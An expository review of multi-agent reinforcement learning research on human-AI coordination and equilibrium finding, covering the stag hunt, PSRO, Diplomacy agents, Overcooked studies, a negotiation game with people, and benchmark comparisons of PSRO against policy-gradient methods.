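In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can't lower an equilibrium player's payoff below the value of the game, but when interests overlap, a partner's mistake can hurt both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games in which an agent moves first and a person second. In the zero-sum game, the agent picks the move that guarantees it 3 points, the person replies badly, and the agent gets 7. In the other game, where both receive the same payoff, the agent picks the move that leads to 8 points each if the person replies well, but the person errs and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

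### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt has an equilibrium where both players hunt stag and another where both hunt hare. NashConv is 0 for both, so a designer can't use it to determine which equilibrium has the higher payoff.

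If the partner hunts stag with probability *q*, stag earns 4*q* on average and hare always earns 3, so stag is the best response only if the partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time. If the partner does so 70% of the time, stag earns 2.8, and an agent that plays its part in the better equilibrium earns less than it would by hunting hare. When the agent hunts stag and its partner hunts hare by mistake, the mistake lowers the partner's payoff by 1 point and the agent's by 4.

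Hunting hare guarantees 3 points, one fewer than hunting stag with a reliable partner. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy is also the safest, so a designer never faces this choice.

PSRO doesn't settle the choice sensibly either. Suppose both populations start with a random policy that hunts stag half the time. Against it, stag earns 2 and hare earns 3, so both players add hare. Hare also does better than the random policy against either policy in the population, so the restricted equilibrium is all hare. The best response to hare is hare, so the loop stops. If both players had started with a policy that hunts stag 80% of the time, the loop would have ended with both hunting stag. The starting policies therefore determine whether the players get 3 or 4, as well as how long the loop takes.

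Two players can also fail to coordinate when neither makes a mistake. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents who meet face to face and have to get past each other. There are two equally good ways to do it, and an agent that has practised only one will collide with a partner who uses the other. A correlated-equilibrium solver could pick one for them, but only if both receive its recommendations.

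### Diplomacy without human data

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and an attack often needs the support of another player's unit. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. A player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all players. The scores add up to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3%.

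Diplomacy is a constant-sum game, but it has seven players, so the guarantee for two-player constant-sum games doesn't apply. If an ally's mistake ruins a joint attack, a third player can benefit.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, starting from randomly initialized networks. On each turn, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among a few candidate actions and uses a form of double oracle to find more candidates. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck.

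In the seven-player game, the main test opponent was SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built by combining imitation of human games with a short search. SearchBot ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular Diplomacy website. Each row of the table shows how one agent scored among six copies of another:

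| Single agent | Six opponents | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among human-like players, but SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA. Even agents from two runs of the same algorithm couldn't play well together, probably because many details of an alliance are arbitrary and each training run settles them differently. For example, two players may both gain by attacking a third, but a support order only works if it exactly matches the attack, so they have to agree on which unit attacks and where.

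The agent in the last two rows started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose actions during training. It learned an equilibrium that worked much better with SearchBot, but among copies of DORA it did as badly as SearchBot did.

### Training that stays close to human play

In a follow-up, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for departing from human play. Their method, DiL-piKL, first trains a policy τ to imitate people. Each player in the simulated games then maximises

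$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the player's policy and the imitation policy, multiplied by a weight λ. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, the best trade-off is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

If τ gave every action the same probability, this would be the logit quantal response, with 1/λ as the sensitivity to payoffs. In DiL-piKL, τ instead reflects how people usually play. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, although B earns 0.1 more. The modelled player chooses B 23% of the time at λ = 0.1 and almost always at λ = 0.01.

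People differ in how closely they follow habit, so DiL-piKL draws λ from a range of values. In the final Diplodocus agents, the other players' λ varies from 0.0001 to 0.1 on most turns, while the agent's own λ is 0.0001. Diplodocus therefore still comes close to a best response, but to players who behave more like people.

The test was a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each. One of them, BRBot, was trained as a best response to the imitation policy alone. The ranks below use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition, and cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. The last column comes from separate games among ten AI agents.

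| Agent | Average score with people | Rank | Score among AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 13% |

DORA's result is poor, but if it averaged 13%, the people in its games averaged 14.5%, so it played about as well as a typical participant.

The standard errors in games with people are 3 to 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish Diplodocus's score from DORA's but not from BRBot's. Bakhtin and colleagues also caution that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus better than the best humans. Among AI agents, where the standard errors are about 1 point, Diplodocus clearly beat BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the imitation policy blunders more than people do, so a best response to it relies on mistakes that real players don't make.

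### Cooking with people

Most studies of AI agents with human partners use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, fill pots with ingredients and deliver the soup, and both receive the same reward for each delivery.

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained together in a population, and agents trained with a model that imitated people. They assigned each of 60 participants one type of agent to play with in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model earned the most in three kitchens and about as much as the best alternative in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In one kitchen, for example, self-play agents used only one of two pots and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

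Strouse and colleagues then obtained better results without human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 agents by self-play and saves each at the start, middle and end of training. It then freezes these versions and trains one new agent as a best response to all of them, which is much like a single round of PSRO with equal weights. In a study with 114 participants, each of whom played with every type of agent, participants delivered more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, by population training or with a human model.

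The agent needed unskilled partners in training. When Strouse and colleagues trained it only with fully trained partners, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a model imitating people and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a random partner. Weak policies can waste training in a competitive game, but here the agent learned from them to cope with partners who contribute little.

People's preferences, rather than mistakes, can also lead them to act in ways the agent doesn't expect. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which a person wants to make tomato soup and a Fictitious Co-Play agent keeps adding onions, which makes the soup worthless. To prepare an agent for such people, its training partners need to differ in preferences as well as skill.

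Partners can also differ in their conventions. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained an agent on a deliberately varied set of conventions and tested it with 25 people in one kitchen. Its average score was higher than the 3.25 players averaged with an expert human partner, but the evidence is only moderately strong (*p* = 0.045) because there were so few participants.

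More recently, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a single agent by self-play in a huge number of randomly generated kitchens. They tested it with 80 people in two kitchens that were new to it. The agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in those same kitchens, but lower than E3T, a self-play method that adds random actions to the partner's play. People still rated the agent as a better partner than E3T. Jha and colleagues found that it collided with people less often, and suggest that adapting to people can lower the score when the people's strategy is poor.

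Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent in many kitchens with frozen partners of different skill levels. The agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In a study where 73 people each played with six agents, it scored highest and people rated it the most adaptable. The comparison did not include E3T.

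With AI partners, Zhang and colleagues could see how the agent adapted. In one situation, it put its onion into the nearest pot if its partner was skilled enough to bring the next one. If the partner was less skilled, the agent walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. This second option depended less on the partner, like hunting hare instead of stag.

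*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trains agents with deliberately imperfect partners, but scores with 40 human participants were still generally lower than scores between AI agents. The paper attributes this to differences in how much the participants had played the game, Overcooked.

Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that the original Overcooked game is inadequate for comparing methods for coordinating with unfamiliar partners. Carroll and colleagues had already suggested that agents might fail mainly because a new partner leads them into unfamiliar situations, and that broader training might fix most of the problem. Jha and colleagues' success with self-play in many kitchens fits this explanation. The studies are therefore good evidence that narrow training fails with people, but weaker evidence that the cause is a choice between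 incompatible equilibria. None of them tested the full PSRO loop.

### Rewarding a response for the other player's payoff

Wang and Wellman (2024), in *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, try to steer PSRO towards better equilibria by changing what each new policy learns to maximise. Two of their alternatives count the other player's payoff as well as the learner's own payoff *u_i*:

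$$\alpha u_i + (1-\alpha)\,u_{-i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha u_i + (1-\alpha)\,u_i u_{-i}.$$

At α = 1, both reduce to the standard objective.

In the stag hunt, the first alternative can change the response to a random partner. Hunting stag gives the learner 2 points on average and the partner 3.5, while hunting hare gives them 3 and 1.5. The learner therefore chooses stag if α is below ⅔. Once both players have added stag, the restricted game has an equilibrium in which both hunt stag. It also has one in which both play randomly, and if the meta-solver selects that one, the next response is stag again and the loop makes no progress.

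Wang and Wellman tested the objectives in a game where two players take turns proposing how to divide several kinds of items, and each has private values for them. The table shows average payoffs when the meta-solver was the restricted equilibrium:

| Objective | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 4.26 | 4.95 | 9.21 |
| Own and other's payoff | 9.24 | 3.44 | 12.68 |
| Own payoff and product | 7.82 | 6.11 | 13.93 |

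Counting the other player's payoff raised the total by 38% but left player 2 worse off. The product raised the total by 51% and benefited both players. Both objectives also raised the total with the other meta-solvers.

The first alternative worked best at α = 0.8, although setting α = 0.5 would make each response maximise the total payoff. To check whether the results were still equilibria in the ordinary sense, Wang and Wellman trained new policies to maximise only their own payoff. These gained only about 0.01 by deviating, though training may have missed larger gains.

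The first alternative also raised both sides' average payoffs in a game about attacking and defending a computer network, from −56.67 to −13.43 for the defender and from 27.50 to 53.43 for the attacker.

A better equilibrium is only useful if the partner also plays it, and Wang and Wellman did not test their agents with people.

### Negotiating with people

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of PSRO with people. It is the published version of the 2023 paper that compared 16 meta-solvers. In its negotiation game, two players divide a pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. The players take turns making proposals, up to ten in total, and both get 0 if they don't agree. Because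 they value the items differently, a good deal can give them well over 10 points combined.

The PSRO agents' responses use tree search. A neural network estimates the opponent's private values, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the opponent is using each policy in the population. The agent can therefore adapt during a negotiation, but its model of the opponent only includes policies that PSRO has found.

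Li and colleagues also used the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal:

$$\max_x \prod_i \big(u_i(x) - d_i\big).$$

Here *d_i* is player *i*'s payoff without a deal, which is 0 in this game. A deal worth 5 points to each player has a product of 25, so it beats a deal worth 8 to one player and 3 to the other, which has a higher total but a product of only 24. In a three-player trading game without human participants, five of the six best meta-solvers used this idea.

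For the human study, Li and colleagues trained more than 100 PSRO agents and had them play each other. They chose the two that earned the most for themselves, the one with the highest combined payoff for both players, and the one with the most equal payoffs. The last two used search to maximize the product of the two players' payoffs, but none of the four used a bargaining meta-solver. A fifth agent was trained by ordinary self-play, without search.

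The study had 346 participants, who earned money for each point. In 483 games between two people, players averaged 6.93 points. The results of the 547 games between a person and an agent were:

| Agent | Person's payoff | Agent's payoff | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
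| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

Li and colleagues conclude that, of the five agents, only the fair agent matched the joint result of two people. Its 95% confidence interval, 6.34 to 7.01, overlaps the interval for human pairs, 6.72 to 7.14, so a modest shortfall is still possible.

The fair agent averaged 5.98 points, about a point less than people earned with each other, while its human partners earned more than they did with other people. Someone who wants an agent to bargain for them might prefer the self-play agent, which earned the most but left its human partners with much less.

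The competitive agents had earned the most against other AI agents, but with people they earned less than the cooperative and fair agents did. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order with people isn't certain, but there is no sign that the competitive agents' advantage carried over.

People reached a deal in 99.8% of games with each other and in 96.2% of games with agents. Each player loses six or seven points when a negotiation fails, so the extra failures account for only about a quarter of the average gap between human pairs and pairs with an agent, and most of the gap came from worse deals.

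The study can't isolate PSRO's contribution, because the self-play agent also lacked search and a model of its opponent. But it shows that PSRO can produce a good negotiating partner without human data, which self-play did not achieve in Diplomacy. Cooperating with people may be easier in the negotiation game than in Diplomacy, since a person can understand and accept a generous offer without knowing any of the agent's conventions.

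## How the method compares with other ways of training

The studies with people tested whether agents could work with partners they had not trained with, and PSRO's first experiments tested this with AI partners. Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with independent reinforcement learning, in which both agents learn at the same time.

### Pairing agents from separate runs

Lanctot and colleagues repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed, then paired the first player from one run with the second player from another. The proportional loss is (*D* − *O*)/*D*, where *D* is the average return of pairs that trained together and *O* is the average for pairs from separate runs. They called this effect joint-policy correlation.

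The main test was laser tag on three small maps. Each agent sees only part of the map and scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. The PSRO agents came from Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, the parallel form of the method, with ten levels. Returns are the two players' combined points:

| Map | Independent: same run | Separate runs | Loss | Parallel PSRO: same run | Separate runs | Loss |
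|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Small 3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Small 4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

The returns for Small 3 imply losses of about 61% and 13%, so the published percentages for that map may be wrong, but the difference between the methods is still large. Most of the benefit on Small 4 came from the first few levels. The loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

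The returns add up both players' points, so a loss means the pair made fewer tags in total. It doesn't measure how badly a determined opponent could beat either agent. The benefit of PSRO also depends on the game. In a game about collecting apples and another about reaching a destination, independent learners lost at most 2.2% when they changed partners. They also earned more with unfamiliar partners than the PSRO agents did, by 6% and 16%.

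### Leduc poker

In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play, which trains one network to respond to the opponent's average play and another to imitate the average of those responses. PSRO's NashConv fell faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the imitating network learns more accurate probabilities for decisions late in a hand, whereas PSRO randomises only once, when it draws a whole policy before the game.

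PSRO earned more against three fixed opponents: a random player, a near-equilibrium program, and a player that always took that program's most probable action. Lanctot and colleagues think the PSRO policies had learned to recognise weaknesses during a hand and adapt to them. They compare the result to the robust counter-strategies of Johanson and colleagues, which also accept some risk in return for larger winnings against weak opponents.

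### StarCraft and Barrage Stratego

AlphaStar is the best-known success associated with PSRO, but researchers classify it differently. Bighashdel and colleagues call it inspired by PSRO, while *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a variant of fictitious play.

Like PSRO, AlphaStar uses reinforcement learning to train new policies against a population of policies. However, *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes that population as a league of different types of agents, some of which look for specific weaknesses in others. AlphaStar also started from imitations of human players, and McAleer and colleagues point out that it is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. Its results are therefore good evidence for training against a varied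 population, but weak evidence for PSRO's particular loop.

Pipeline PSRO, which McAleer and colleagues used for Barrage Stratego, is much closer to the original PSRO. It trains several responses in parallel but keeps PSRO's convergence guarantee. They used one population for both seats, because each policy could observe which seat it had. The agent beat the existing programs, and although those programs were weak, the wins are better evidence for PSRO's loop than AlphaStar's results.

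AI agents have since reached a superhuman level in full Stratego. Kubíček and colleagues credit this to regularised policy gradients, a family of methods that doesn't need a population.

### A test in five larger games

Policy-gradient methods adjust a network directly, making actions more probable if they earned more than expected. Researchers had mostly dismissed these methods for games with hidden information, because plain self-play can cycle. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy gradients would do well if tuned properly.

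Most earlier comparisons relied on Leduc poker, which has only 936 situations that a player can distinguish. Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in such a small game depends on numerical precision in situations that keep recurring, while a large game requires sensible play in situations the agent has never seen. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with 6 to 27 million distinguishable situations.

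One of the games is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players can't see each other's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, but loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms:

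- PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, which are based on best responses
- ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation, which applies regret matching at every decision
- R-NaD, a less standard policy-gradient method that DeepMind used for Stratego
- PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which they class as generic policy gradients

For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three runs each. They then ran the best five combinations ten more times with new seeds. The total was 7,000 runs of 10 million steps, which took more than 345,000 processor hours.

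The three generic policy gradients did best, and about equally well. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was uncompetitive everywhere. PSRO was largely uncompetitive. It did poorly in both versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and in Abrupt Dark Hex. In ordinary Dark Hex, it reached an equilibrium with several combinations of settings, but only in some runs. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

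PSRO's occasional success in Dark Hex may be due to an unusual feature of the game. The first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a single lucky response can be an equilibrium strategy.

### Longer training for each response

If poor responses caused PSRO's results, longer training might help. Rudolph and colleagues tried this by raising the range of training games per response from 125–8,000 to 2,500–160,000. In the table, a score of 1 means that a best-responding opponent wins every game. Each figure is the score that only the best tenth of the settings beat or matched:

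| Game | 125–8,000 games per response | 2,500–160,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The median was between 0.98 and 1 throughout. MMD scored about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, although those figures come from trained attackers and could be too low.

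Longer training in each round probably made the results worse because the total stayed at 10 million steps. If a game lasts ten steps, 160,000 training games for each of two players use 3.2 million steps, so the total allows only about three rounds. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether better responses would help if the number of rounds stayed the same.

Exact responses don't guarantee fast progress either. Rudolph and colleagues also ran ordinary fictitious play, which computes exact responses, for 512 iterations. In the three games where PSRO did poorly, the exploitability of fictitious play was still 6 to 18 times that of counterfactual regret minimisation after the same number of iterations. Double oracle might do better than fictitious play, since it computes its mixtures differently.

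### How far the result extends

Rudolph and colleagues say their experiments support their hypothesis but don't establish it. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only the original version of PSRO. Preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps. Good settings for PSRO may also lie outside the range they searched.

Part of the gap may also come from the difference between DQN and PPO rather than between a population and self-play. PSRO used DQN, an older method that learns the value of each action, as its response oracle, and Rudolph and colleagues did not try PPO in that role.

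The policy gradients also had a better starting point for tuning. Their settings include an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random. Rudolph and colleagues took its default value of 0.05 from earlier work on MMD, whereas popular software libraries use 0 to 0.01. The best average results came from values between 0.05 and 0.2. This helps explain why PPO had looked so weak in earlier papers, but it also means knowledge of these games informed the default settings for the policy gradients and not those for PSRO.

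### Avoiding cycles without best responses

MMD shows most clearly how a policy gradient can avoid cycling. If *q*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a* against the opponent's current policy, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

The first term favours actions with high value. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, called the magnet, and the third keeps the policy close to its previous version.

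The effect is easy to calculate in one of Kubíček and colleagues' test games. Two players each choose a number between −1 and 1. The first player earns the product of the two numbers and the second loses it. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium. The best response to any number other than 0 is 1 or −1, so players who always best-respond switch between those two numbers.

Smaller steps alone do not prevent this. Suppose each player changes their number by a tenth of the other player's number, in the direction that raises their own payoff. Each step then increases the distance of the pair of numbers from (0, 0) by about 0.5%, so the pair spirals outwards.

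If we subtract from each player's payoff 0.1 times the squared distance between their number and a magnet, and place the magnet at (1, 0), the same small steps converge to about (0.04, −0.19). This reduces the distance from equilibrium from 1 to about 0.2. If the players move the magnet to this point and continue, the distance falls to 0.04, and after another move to 0.008. Neither player computes a best response or stores a population.

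If the magnet stays fixed, it keeps pulling the players' strategies toward it, so they generally don't reach a Nash equilibrium. In games with a finite set of actions, MMD then converges to a quantal response equilibrium.

*NashPG* proves that repeatedly moving the magnet leads to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Each move brings the policies closer to equilibrium, by a measure related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, although exploitability may not fall with every move. The proof assumes that each stage fully converges before the magnet moves, so it doesn't cover the version with neural networks. That version stores only the current policy and the magnet. It matched or beat earlier methods of its kind in Leduc poker, Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe.

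PPO has no magnet, but its entropy bonus works much like a pull towards uniform play. PPO also limits the size of each update. It did well in the five games, but Kubíček and colleagues warn that it can still converge to highly exploitable policies in self-play.

### Reducing noise in self-play

Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, improved on PPO by changing how it estimates an action's value. PPO's estimate depends partly on the random choices players make later in the game. In most single-player tasks this randomness fades as the agent learns, but an equilibrium policy may have to stay random. Fan and Farina's method, VRPO, replaces the later choices actually made with an average over all possible ones. A second network, which receives the hidden information during training, supplies the values for this average.

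VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned policy-gradient methods in Liar's Dice and both abrupt games, with about 5% more computation. Fan and Farina's baselines also did better than the policy gradients in Rudolph and colleagues' experiments. Fan and Farina did not test PSRO and used a different training budget, so VRPO's improvement can't simply be added to the gap that Rudolph and colleagues found.

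### Games with continuous actions

Kubíček and colleagues did compare PSRO with their own method, which extends regularised policy gradients to games where an action can be any number in a range, such as a bet of any size. In the sequential games, their policy at each decision is a mixture of up to four bell-shaped distributions over that range. PSRO computed its responses with PPO, so this comparison avoids the problem with DQN.

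The games were versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker with continuous bets, and two versions of Blotto in which players divide resources over three or five turns. In their summary, Kubíček and colleagues say that their method matches or beats PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. Their detailed results are more favourable to PSRO, which ended closer to equilibrium when training continued, although the new method reached strong strategies much sooner.

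They attribute PSRO's better final result to its growing population. Each round of PSRO adds another distribution to the mixture, while the new method is limited to a number chosen in advance. PSRO also came closer to equilibrium in a one-shot game whose equilibrium spreads over a continuous range of actions.

Part of the computation PSRO needs may go to its payoff table, since Kubíček and colleagues set it to use 20,000 samples per payoff estimate. The final scores are also uncertain, because only those for Kuhn poker are exact. The scores for the other games depend on trained attackers, which were sometimes so weak that measured exploitability in Blotto was negative, even though true exploitability can't be negative.

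Both new policy-gradient methods work in full-size no-limit Texas hold'em. Against the strong program Slumbot, VRPO won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands. Kubíček and colleagues' agent won 13.5 ± 36.7 thousandths over 900,000 hands, so it was about equal to Slumbot.

The poker experiment also shows that an agent trained by self-play can still forget what it has learned. In early runs, Kubíček and colleagues' agent kept improving against its own older versions but got much worse against Slumbot. It had stopped making certain bets, so it no longer practised responding to them. They fixed this partly by making the agent choose a random type of action 1% of the time. PSRO guards against the same problem by keeping old policies, but only if the mixture still gives them some weight.

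### Variants without results on the new benchmarks

Rudolph and colleagues list the games that earlier papers used. None of the PSRO variants on the list had exact results for the five new benchmarks. Pipeline PSRO, Anytime PSRO, Self-Play PSRO and Fusion-PSRO all relied largely on Leduc poker, sometimes with a smaller version of Liar's Dice or Battleship. Rudolph and colleagues' comparison also leaves out newer variants, including Zhang and colleagues' Global PSRO, Bighashdel and colleagues' method for sharing training games, and Liu and colleagues' simulation-free version.

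Some of these variants address likely causes of PSRO's poor results. Sharing training games or skipping the payoff simulations would leave more of a fixed budget for new responses, and Self-Play PSRO adds policies that already randomise. A budget of 10 million steps may still be too small for these variants, so a fair comparison would need longer runs for every method.
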